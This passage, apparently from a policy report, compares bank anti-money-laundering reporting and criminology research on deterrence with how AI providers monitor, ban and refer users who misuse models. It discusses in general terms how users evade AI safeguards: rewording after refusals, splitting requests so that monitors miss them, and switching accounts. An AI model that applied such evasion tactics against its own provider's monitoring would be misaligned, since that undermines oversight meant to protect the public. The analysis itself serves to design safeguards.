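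Investigators usually hadn't collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law. Prosecutors therefore had to drop many pending cases after the decision, and people began to challenge past convictions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. Congress changed the law within the year. For offences completed after 23 September 1994, prosecutors only have to prove that the defendant acted to avoid a report. The business owner in Ginsburg's example would be committing a crime, even if she had earned the money honestly.

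The government can also try to seize the money itself. In one case that the Court cites, an "eccentric old woman" who hid hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house made a gift of cash. The recipient deposited it in amounts below $10,000 and said this was to protect the donor's privacy and avoid burglary attempts. The government brought a forfeiture action and won without a trial, but an appeal court overturned that result in 1992 because a jury could believe the explanation. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, and FinCEN's annual review counts arrests and convictions but not the innocent people whom banks report.

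A virologist who rewords a question after a mistaken refusal is, much like the business owner, trying to get past a rule aimed at someone else. A provider has good reason to look more closely at someone who keeps doing this. But if it banned people for avoiding a filter, whatever their purpose, it would make the mistake that worried Ginsburg.

### Secrecy, sharing and identity checks

A bank that files a SAR can't tell the customer. If someone demands the report in a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN. Customers may know that banks file such reports, but they can't find out whether they are the subject of one or what prompted it. Like delayed bans on AI services, this secrecy makes it harder for criminals to learn from their mistakes, but also harder for innocent customers to correct a false report.

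The law protects banks from liability for reporting someone and for not telling that person about the report. If AI companies had the same protection, they would have less reason to check their suspicions before reporting someone.

Banks have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) after they notice something suspicious, or 60 if they need time to identify a suspect. For urgent matters, such as ongoing laundering, they must also phone the authorities immediately. An ordinary SAR resembles the less urgent kind of referral that might have suited the Tumbler Ridge case.

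Two programmes help connect accounts at different banks. Under section 314(a), investigators send a suspect's name through FinCEN to financial institutions, which search their records for it. In the 2025 fiscal year, investigators asked about 6,883 people and companies and got 64,259 positive responses, or more than nine for each name. Under section 314(b), institutions can share their suspicions directly with each other. More than 65,480 SARs mentioned this kind of sharing, up from 48,223 a year earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). These were only 1.4 per cent of SARs, so most reports probably rely on one institution's information.

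Identity checks make all of this easier. Anyone who buys a cashier's check with $3,000 or more in cash must have an account at that bank or show identification. When a company opens an account, the bank must identify everyone who owns at least a quarter of it and one person who controls it. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* explains that banks may usually rely on what the customer says about ownership, so a company could still hide its real owner behind someone else. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed to make permanent a February relaxation that lets banks skip repeat ownership checks when an existing customer opens another account.

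### How many reports lead to an investigation

Investigators often consult the reports, and searched FinCEN's data almost 64 million times in the 2025 fiscal year. In a survey answered by about 1,400 users, 91 per cent found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the survey less useful.

Figures from the tax authority's criminal investigators are more informative. IRS (2026) reports that almost 89 per cent of their investigations had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank report or similar filing, but only 11.7 per cent began with one. The first figure is hard to interpret because people suspected of financial crime often handle a lot of money, and the IRS doesn't say how often similar people who aren't under investigation appear in the same records.

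Of the investigations that began with a filing, 89.3 per cent began with a SAR and 9.2 per cent with a CTR. Since banks and other institutions file about 4.5 times as many CTRs as SARs, each SAR was roughly 40 times as likely as a CTR to start an investigation. This ratio is approximate because some investigations begin with reports from earlier years, but it suggests that a person's judgement that something is wrong is far more useful than a fixed limit for finding new suspects.

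Currency transaction reports (CTRs) seem to help more once investigators have a suspect. In about 60 per cent of the investigations the IRS opened, the main subject had an aggregated CTR, which banks file after adding together several transactions from one day. Without the daily total, investigators would have had less information in many of those cases.

All these percentages are shares of investigations. The share of reports that contribute to an investigation looks much smaller. FinCEN lists about 20,000 SARs on subjects of five FBI programmes, which cover crimes such as terrorism, corruption and complex fraud. That equals about 0.4 per cent of the SARs filed in the 2025 fiscal year. The share that investigators use must be higher, since other agencies use the same reports and a SAR may become relevant years later.

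### How much criminal money the authorities recover

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives the harshest well-known estimate, that anti-money-laundering policy as a whole affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. According to the underlying figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities recover about $3 billion a year of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties.

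Pol acknowledges that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings can't be definitive, but large errors wouldn't change the basic result. If authorities recovered three times as much and criminals earned only a third as much, authorities would still recover less than 1 per cent of criminal earnings. A 2011 United Nations estimate, cited by interest.co.nz, put the share at 0.2 per cent.

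A more serious problem is that the share of money recovered doesn't measure how much crime the rules prevent. If a would-be drug dealer gives up because there is no safe way to bank the profits, nothing is seized and the estimate misses the benefit. *Uncomfortable truths* finds similarly low recovery rates but treats them only as a provisional proxy for effectiveness. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, asks more broadly whether taxpayers get value for money, and any answer would have to include the crimes the rules prevented.

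The economist Samuel Haak shows that changes in the amount of money laundered are also a misleading guide to how well criminals are doing, because the amount depends partly on the value of their dirty income. This doesn't justify stricter rules, though, since Haak thinks they may reduce crime less than people have supposed.

The recovery rate also differs from the risk of being stopped. A launderer who loses one deposit in 1,000 and keeps the rest has taken only a small loss. If each lost deposit led to an arrest, the chance of arrest over 1,000 deposits would be 63 per cent. An AI provider that blocks a few requests and bans a few replaceable accounts is imposing something closer to a small loss than to an arrest.

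Recovery rates can be much higher when someone reports a particular theft quickly. FinCEN runs a programme that helps victims of online fraud by contacting its counterparts abroad. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses to the programme. Foreign partners froze half of that, and victims got $95.5 million back. These cases have a known victim and a transfer to follow, which a suspicious pattern of deposits often lacks.

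### Too many reports

If a government responds to poor results by fining banks more heavily for the launderers they miss, the banks' reports can become less informative, according to Takáts (2006) in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. In his model, banks watch transactions and authorities use their reports to choose whom to investigate. If the fines are excessive, banks protect themselves by reporting even transactions that they don't find very suspicious.

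Suppose a bank notices 100 transactions that each have a 20 per cent chance of being laundering, and 10,000 that each have a 0.1 per cent chance. Each report costs $100 to prepare. If the bank expects a $10,000 fine for each laundering case it fails to report, reporting is worth the cost only for the first group. Investigators then receive 100 reports, of which about 20 concern real laundering.

If the expected fine rises to $200,000, the bank reports both groups, because even a 0.1 per cent chance of the fine now costs $200 on average. Investigators receive 10,100 reports, of which about 30 are real. If they have time for only 100 and choose at random, they will find a launderer in fewer than one year out of three, instead of 20 every year.

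The outcome is this bad only if investigators can't tell strong reports from weak ones. If the bank stated its honest estimate in each report, they could start with the strongest and still find 20. But a bank that fears a fine may describe every case as worrying. Takáts considers the evidence consistent with the model's predictions. Banks certainly face pressure, since FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year.

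Heavy fines for AI companies that miss an attacker could flood the police with weak reports in the same way. Penalising careless review instead would prevent some of these reports, and FinCEN proposed something similar for banks in April 2026. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* describes a rule that would judge banks on whether their systems are effective, and says FinCEN accepts that banks can't detect and report everything.

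### Moving the threshold

The $10,000 limit has never been adjusted for inflation. GAO (2024), Congress's audit office, calculates that an inflation-adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of CTRs by at least 90 per cent. Several proposals would raise it by less. A Senate bill from October 2025 would raise the limit for CTRs to $30,000 and the main limit for SARs from $5,000 to $10,000, according to Benesch's *The “Streamline Act” Seeks to Raise Reporting Thresholds*. The House version, the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), also proposes $30,000 for CTRs. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was moving towards looser requirements, according to Hill's *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (2026). The Treasury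 may also consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

Near the Mexican border, the government has instead lowered the reporting threshold. Until March 2027, money transmitters, currency exchanges and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, FinCEN also encourages them to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) when customers seem to be keeping transactions below the new threshold.

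A lower limit takes more work to avoid. The table shows the fewest transactions that could move $100,000 without a CTR if no business added them together.

| Reporting limit | Where it applies | Transactions needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Some money businesses near the border | 101 |
| $10,000 | The general rule | 10 |
| $30,000 | Proposed in Congress | 4 |
| $72,880 | The old limit adjusted for inflation | 2 |

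Someone who makes 101 small payments leaves a much clearer pattern than someone who makes four large ones. Raising the reporting limit therefore means losing some evidence of structuring as well as some currency transaction reports. But a low limit produces far more reports about people who have done nothing wrong.

The IRS defends the current limit by noting that the median CTR in its investigations was for only about $12,000. But most CTRs are for fairly small amounts, so the low median doesn't show that the small ones mattered to the cases. GAO thinks the government could reduce the number of unused CTRs without making the system less useful to investigators.

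### What AI providers can copy

Banks can add up deposits because every dollar is worth the same, but answers from an AI model have no common unit. One answer may contain most of what a dangerous project needs while fifty others repeat a textbook, and two answers that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built adds up suspicion scores across accounts, but these scores measure how worrying the requests look, which can be very different from how much the answers help. The monitor also has to identify which requests belong together before it can add their scores, whereas a bank can count all of a customer's cash without knowing what the customer plans to do with it.

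The public $10,000 limit also makes evasion by bank customers easier to recognise, because daily deposits of $9,900 stand out. AI providers keep their thresholds secret, so attackers won't cluster just below them. The closest equivalent to those deposits is probably a series of refusals followed by reworded requests, which a provider can see only if it records refusals.

Banks can also link activity to a person much more easily than AI providers can. They usually know a customer's legal name and date of birth, while many AI accounts are tied to little more than an email address and a payment card.

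American AI companies have no equivalent of FinCEN, which is the biggest institutional difference from banking. They report child sexual abuse material to a single national clearing house, but each company chooses where to send other referrals. AI companies share technical signs of attack with one another, but three companies could each have a weak suspicion about the same person without anyone seeing all three suspicions.

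A central database of AI reports would be much more intrusive than FinCEN's, because a conversation can reveal far more about someone than a cash deposit can. If AI companies filed reports as readily as banks do, the database could also fill with the confessions, jokes and novels of people who pose no danger.

The section 314(a) system might be a better model, because it begins with a suspect. Police who were worried about someone could ask several AI companies at once whether they had flagged or banned that person, and the companies would search only for the names they received. In Tumbler Ridge, officers who had removed guns from the family home might have learned about the banned account this way. The search would still miss an attacker who registered under a false name. Lawmakers would also need to limit it to well-founded suspicions, as the bank version does.

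## What crime research shows about certain and severe punishment

People who might commit a crime seem to respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. That is encouraging for AI providers, which have no power to imprison anyone but can improve their monitoring. However, getting caught deters people only if it leads to consequences they care about, and a ban is often only a minor inconvenience.

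### Stopping people and discouraging them

A burglar in prison can't break into houses, which criminologists call *incapacitation*. When fear of prison keeps someone from attempting a burglary, that is *deterrence*. The survival formula covers only incapacitation, because it assumes every actor starts the campaign and keeps trying until they finish or the provider stops them.

Incapacitation lasts only as long as the restriction does. About half of the people who leave US prisons are back inside within three years, according to Doleac's *Encouraging Desistance from Crime*. Being punished also doesn't seem to deter people from reoffending. Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that imprisonment, compared with punishments outside prison, either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it.

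Deterrence prevents the damage and the need to investigate and punish, but it is hard to observe. A provider's logs record the people it blocked and banned, not those who decided against trying. If bans fall, the provider may be deterring more people or missing more of those who try.

### Becker's model of crime

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats crime as a choice like any other. People offend if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. The expected utility of an offence is

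*EU* = *q* *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *q*) *U*(*Y*),

where *q* is the chance of conviction, *Y* is the gain, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, and *U* is how much the person values each outcome. (Becker calls the chance of conviction *p*, which here already means the chance of getting past a safeguard.)

Suppose the gain is 100, the punishment is 500 and the chance of conviction is 10 per cent. Someone who is neutral about risk expects to gain 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50. Doubling either the chance of conviction or the punishment reduces this to zero.

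People who aren't neutral about risk respond more strongly to one change than the other. A small percentage increase in the chance of conviction, *q*, lowers expected utility in proportion to *q*[*U*(*Y*) − *U*(*Y* − *f*)]. The same percentage increase in the punishment, *f*, lowers it in proportion to *q f U*′(*Y* − *f*), where *U*′ is the value of a little extra money. Harsher punishment has the larger effect on a cautious person, who minds each further loss more than the last, while a higher chance of conviction has the larger effect on someone who enjoys risk.

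Judges had long said that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. In Becker's model, this means offenders must like risk. Becker cites two analyses of seven serious crimes across US states, which usually found that the chance of conviction had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. But Nagin argues that state comparisons from that period can't separate cause from effect, since crime rates also influence punishment. He also says they mix deterrence with incapacitation.

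The model also has the troubling implication that, if offenders are neutral about risk, a government can save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few extremely harshly, because catching people is expensive. Becker notes objections, such as that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is too severe. An AI provider that did little monitoring but reported everyone it flagged to the police would be following a similar policy. Becker's formula adds up the damage from crime and the costs of catching and punishing offenders, but it has no term for punishing innocent people. That would be a serious omission for an AI provider, because most users with a single flag may be innocent.

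Better legal opportunities also reduce crime in this model. Anthropic's bounties for reporting universal jailbreaks are an example, since they give a skilled person a legal way to earn money from a discovery that might otherwise go to a criminal.

### Doubling the risk or doubling the loss

The ten-step campaign differs from Becker's model in one important way. Becker's offender keeps the gain even if convicted, while an actor who is stopped partway through a campaign gets nothing for finishing. If *S* is the chance of finishing, *G* the gain and *L* the loss from being stopped, the expected value of starting is

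*SG* − (1 − *S*)*L*.

With *p* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.01, *S* is 68 per cent. The table shows the expected value for a gain of 100 and two possible losses.

| Change | Chance of finishing | Starting loss of 100 | Starting loss of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | +35 | −30 |
| Double the stopping risk | 46% | −7 | −115 |
| Double the loss | 68% | +3 | −127 |

When the starting loss is 100, the campaign is still barely worthwhile if the loss doubles, but it is not worthwhile if the stopping risk doubles. Doubling the loss has the larger effect once the starting loss exceeds about 1.9 times the gain.

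That reversal matters mainly for someone who would suffer badly for not trying, such as a criminal in debt to a violent gang. Well before that point, either change would deter an actor who is neutral about risk and loses nothing by staying out.

Caution can also reverse the ranking. If a loss of 200 feels more than about 2.3 times as bad as a loss of 100, doubling the loss has the larger effect even in the first column of results. We therefore can't prove by arithmetic that certainty deters people more than severity does, and need evidence about how people behave.

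### What the reviews found

In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) review the economic research, mainly from the previous twenty years. They find considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legal jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment.

Nagin reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter that builds on his own 2013 review. He sets aside most studies of imprisonment rates because they mix deterrence with incapacitation, and relies on five that he finds convincing:

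| Threat | Deterrent effect |
|---|---|
| A short time in jail for not paying a court fine | Substantial |
| 25 years or more for a third serious offence in California | About 20% fewer arrests |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | None apparent |
| Adult courts from the age of 18 in Florida | Too small to distinguish from zero |
| Adult courts, in a national survey of young men | No convincing change in reported crime |

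The experiment with unpaid fines suggests that a short punishment can be effective if it is almost certain. The Californian law also had an effect, but the researchers calculated that such long imprisonment probably cost far more than the benefit was worth. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters few people, if any. Similarly, a provider might gain more by introducing a small penalty where there was none than by extending a long suspension.

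The evidence on policing is stronger, because police numbers sometimes change suddenly for reasons unrelated to crime. When terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., led to more police around the National Mall, crime there fell. In a Minneapolis experiment, researchers roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent.

Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visible before it happens. He finds no good evidence that responding faster to calls leads to more arrests, and doubts that better investigations raise the risk of capture much. In 1944, after the German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. AI misuse may be more like fraud in this respect, because no police are present when someone uses an AI.

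He also narrows the usual claim about certainty, because almost all the evidence concerns the chance of getting caught. Punishment also requires prosecutors to charge the person and a court to convict and sentence them, and there is little evidence on the effect of making those later steps more likely. For an AI provider, research on policing therefore supports better detection more clearly than it supports automatic bans or referrals.

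Severity may still matter in some cases. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, examines a study of prisoners whom Italy released early under a pardon. Those who reoffended could have to serve the rest of their old sentence on top of the new one. Prisoners had 7.4 per cent fewer convictions for each 10 per cent increase in the sentence they faced. But prisoners with less time left to serve had also spent longer in overcrowded prisons, which may have made them more likely to reoffend. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's 2013 review, goes too far in calling the certainty of getting caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than punishment.

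Newer work mostly keeps the same ranking. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last, but it cites the earlier reviews, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), a post by the writers of a book on the subject, argues that most research misses how the three interact. The criticism is fair, because even certain punishment can't deter someone who doesn't mind it.

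Some police forces combine certainty with severity for a few people at high risk of offending. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police called gang members to meetings and warned them that any serious violence would bring every available legal penalty on the whole gang. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* reviews 50 controlled evaluations of such programmes and finds a 23 per cent reduction in crime overall. Only nine of the evaluations were randomised, and Nagin notes that later estimates for one town were much more modest than the dramatic early results. A provider could similarly send a specific warning to a user whose account has several serious flags, but the warning might prompt a determined attacker to change accounts.

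### The HOPE probation trials

Judge Steven Alm designed Hawaii's Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE). Probationers take random drug tests, and any violation quickly leads to a short jail stay. The program is close to a direct test of whether swift, certain and mild punishment works.

A randomised trial of HOPE in Hawaii found large reductions in reoffending. Partly because of that result, HOPE spread to 28 states, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, which reviews trials of social programmes.

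The results weren't replicated elsewhere. *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation at sites in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Arrests were largely similar in the two groups. At two sites, courts revoked probation, which can lead to prison, more often for people on HOPE. With those revocations and the cost of drug tests and warrants, HOPE might not save money either. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates such programmes, now rates HOPE "Ineffective".

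Hawaii may have done so much better because Alm ran the programme with more commitment than judges who adopted it later. Ordinary probation may also have been weaker in Hawaii, leaving more room for improvement, or the original result may have been partly luck. We can't tell from the arrest figures which explanation is right. But a trial of a similar programme in Delaware also found little difference in arrests, so poor management at the four new sites is unlikely to be the only reason they did worse.

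The replication doesn't show that more certain punishment is useless. HOPE made punishment for breaking probation rules more certain, but it didn't put more police on the street, the approach with the strongest evidence for deterrence. The replication also compared HOPE with ordinary probation, not with no supervision. The researchers caution against abandoning every programme of this kind, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage*.

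Still, AI providers should be careful about assuming that quick, mild penalties will change behaviour. A 24-hour suspension after a forbidden request is much like a short jail stay after a failed drug test, and may stop someone for a day without changing what they do afterwards.

### How people judge their own risk

People can respond only to the risk they believe they face. *Arrested Development* cites several studies that looked for a link between the real risk of punishment and people's beliefs about it, and none found one. If that is generally true, a provider could double users' risk of being stopped without deterring anyone, because users wouldn't know. But people's beliefs do reflect the law to some extent. In the national survey that Nagin cites, young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they became old enough for adult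 courts.

Personal experience also changes beliefs. Anwar and Loughran estimate in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders* that an arrest after a single crime raises a young offender's perceived chance of getting caught by 6.3 per cent. If that is a relative increase, someone who thought the chance was 50 per cent would now put it at about 53. Offenders lower their estimates when they get away with a crime, according to Reclaiming Futures' *Deterrence*, a summary of the research. Experienced offenders eventually stop changing their estimates, and an arrest for one type of crime seems to affect only beliefs about that type.

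An actor's experience affects how much a ban changes their estimate of the risk. Suppose an actor thinks one attempt in ten leads to a ban, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had watched ten attempts and seen one ban. A ban after their first attempt raises the estimate to 2/11, or 18 per cent. If they instead fail forty times without consequences, as an average actor in the ten-step campaign might, the estimate falls to 1/50, or 2 per cent. A ban after that raises it only to about 4 per cent.

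Ignoring early failures can therefore make a campaign seem safer to the actor than it is. Silent flags have the same effect, because a user who doesn't know about a flag thinks they got away with the attempt. A visible warning after the first few failures might prevent this. But if the research on young offenders applies to AI misuse, a warning about malware may do little to discourage the same user from attempting fraud.

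People who have been punished sometimes think they are less likely to get caught again. *Can punishment encourage offending* (Pogarsky and Piquero, 2003) discusses two possible explanations. One, called "resetting", is that punishment makes offenders less afraid because they fall for the gambler's fallacy and think it would take extraordinarily bad luck to get caught twice. The other is selection, since the people who get caught most are often the most committed offenders and may have feared punishment less from the start. The preliminary study didn't establish either explanation.

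A banned user who opens a new account could make the same mistake and feel safe even if the provider is more likely to recognise them.

Uncertainty about the risk of punishment may itself deter people. In *On ambiguity in perceptions of risk*, Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues point out that people rarely know the exact chance of punishment. They find some evidence that people are "ambiguity averse" when they might lose something, meaning they prefer a known risk to an uncertain one. Someone who believes the chance of a ban is between zero and 20 per cent might then be more cautious than someone who knows it is exactly 10 per cent.

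This gives providers another reason to keep their ban thresholds secret. But secrecy is unlikely to deter someone convinced that the risk is close to zero, and it could also discourage honest people. A toxicologist who doesn't know which questions might get them banned may avoid asking legitimate ones.

### What this means for AI misuse

Bans mostly work by incapacitation. Suppose a ban is final but the actor loses only the chance to finish. At *h* = 0.05, the ten-step campaign still has an expected value of +16, so an actor whose time is worth less than that would start. The provider would stop 84 per cent of these campaigns without deterring any of the actors. If a stopped actor also lost 100, the expected value would be −68 and the same actor would not start.

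Losses other than prison can also deter people. Nagin suggests that people may fear arrest partly because friends, family and employers will find out, whatever the court decides. An ordinary account ban is private, so it doesn't have this effect. Telling a company that an employee is misusing its AI account could be a much stronger deterrent, though a mistaken report could damage an innocent person's career.

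A visible safeguard may work somewhat like a police patrol, by persuading people that an attempt isn't worth making. Patrols don't seem to push much crime into nearby streets, and some studies even found less crime there. The same may not hold online, where moving to a competitor or an open-weight model may take only a few minutes.

Crime studies can only suggest how AI users would respond to monitoring. A provider could test this directly by blocking the same requests for all users and warning a random subset that further attempts may lead to a ban. It could then compare how often each group tries again, including through any new accounts it can link to them. Fewer attempts in the warned group would be encouraging, although some of those users might have gone elsewhere.

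Even a credible threat won't deter everyone. Someone who expects to die in an attack has little reason to fear prison, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed herself. In such cases, a referral helps only if it leads someone to intervene before the attack. Hackers working for a government may also have little to fear if it protects them from arrest. Making the service less useful to them can work better than threatening them, as it did when Z.ai gave up trying to copy Claude Fable 5's hacking abilities.
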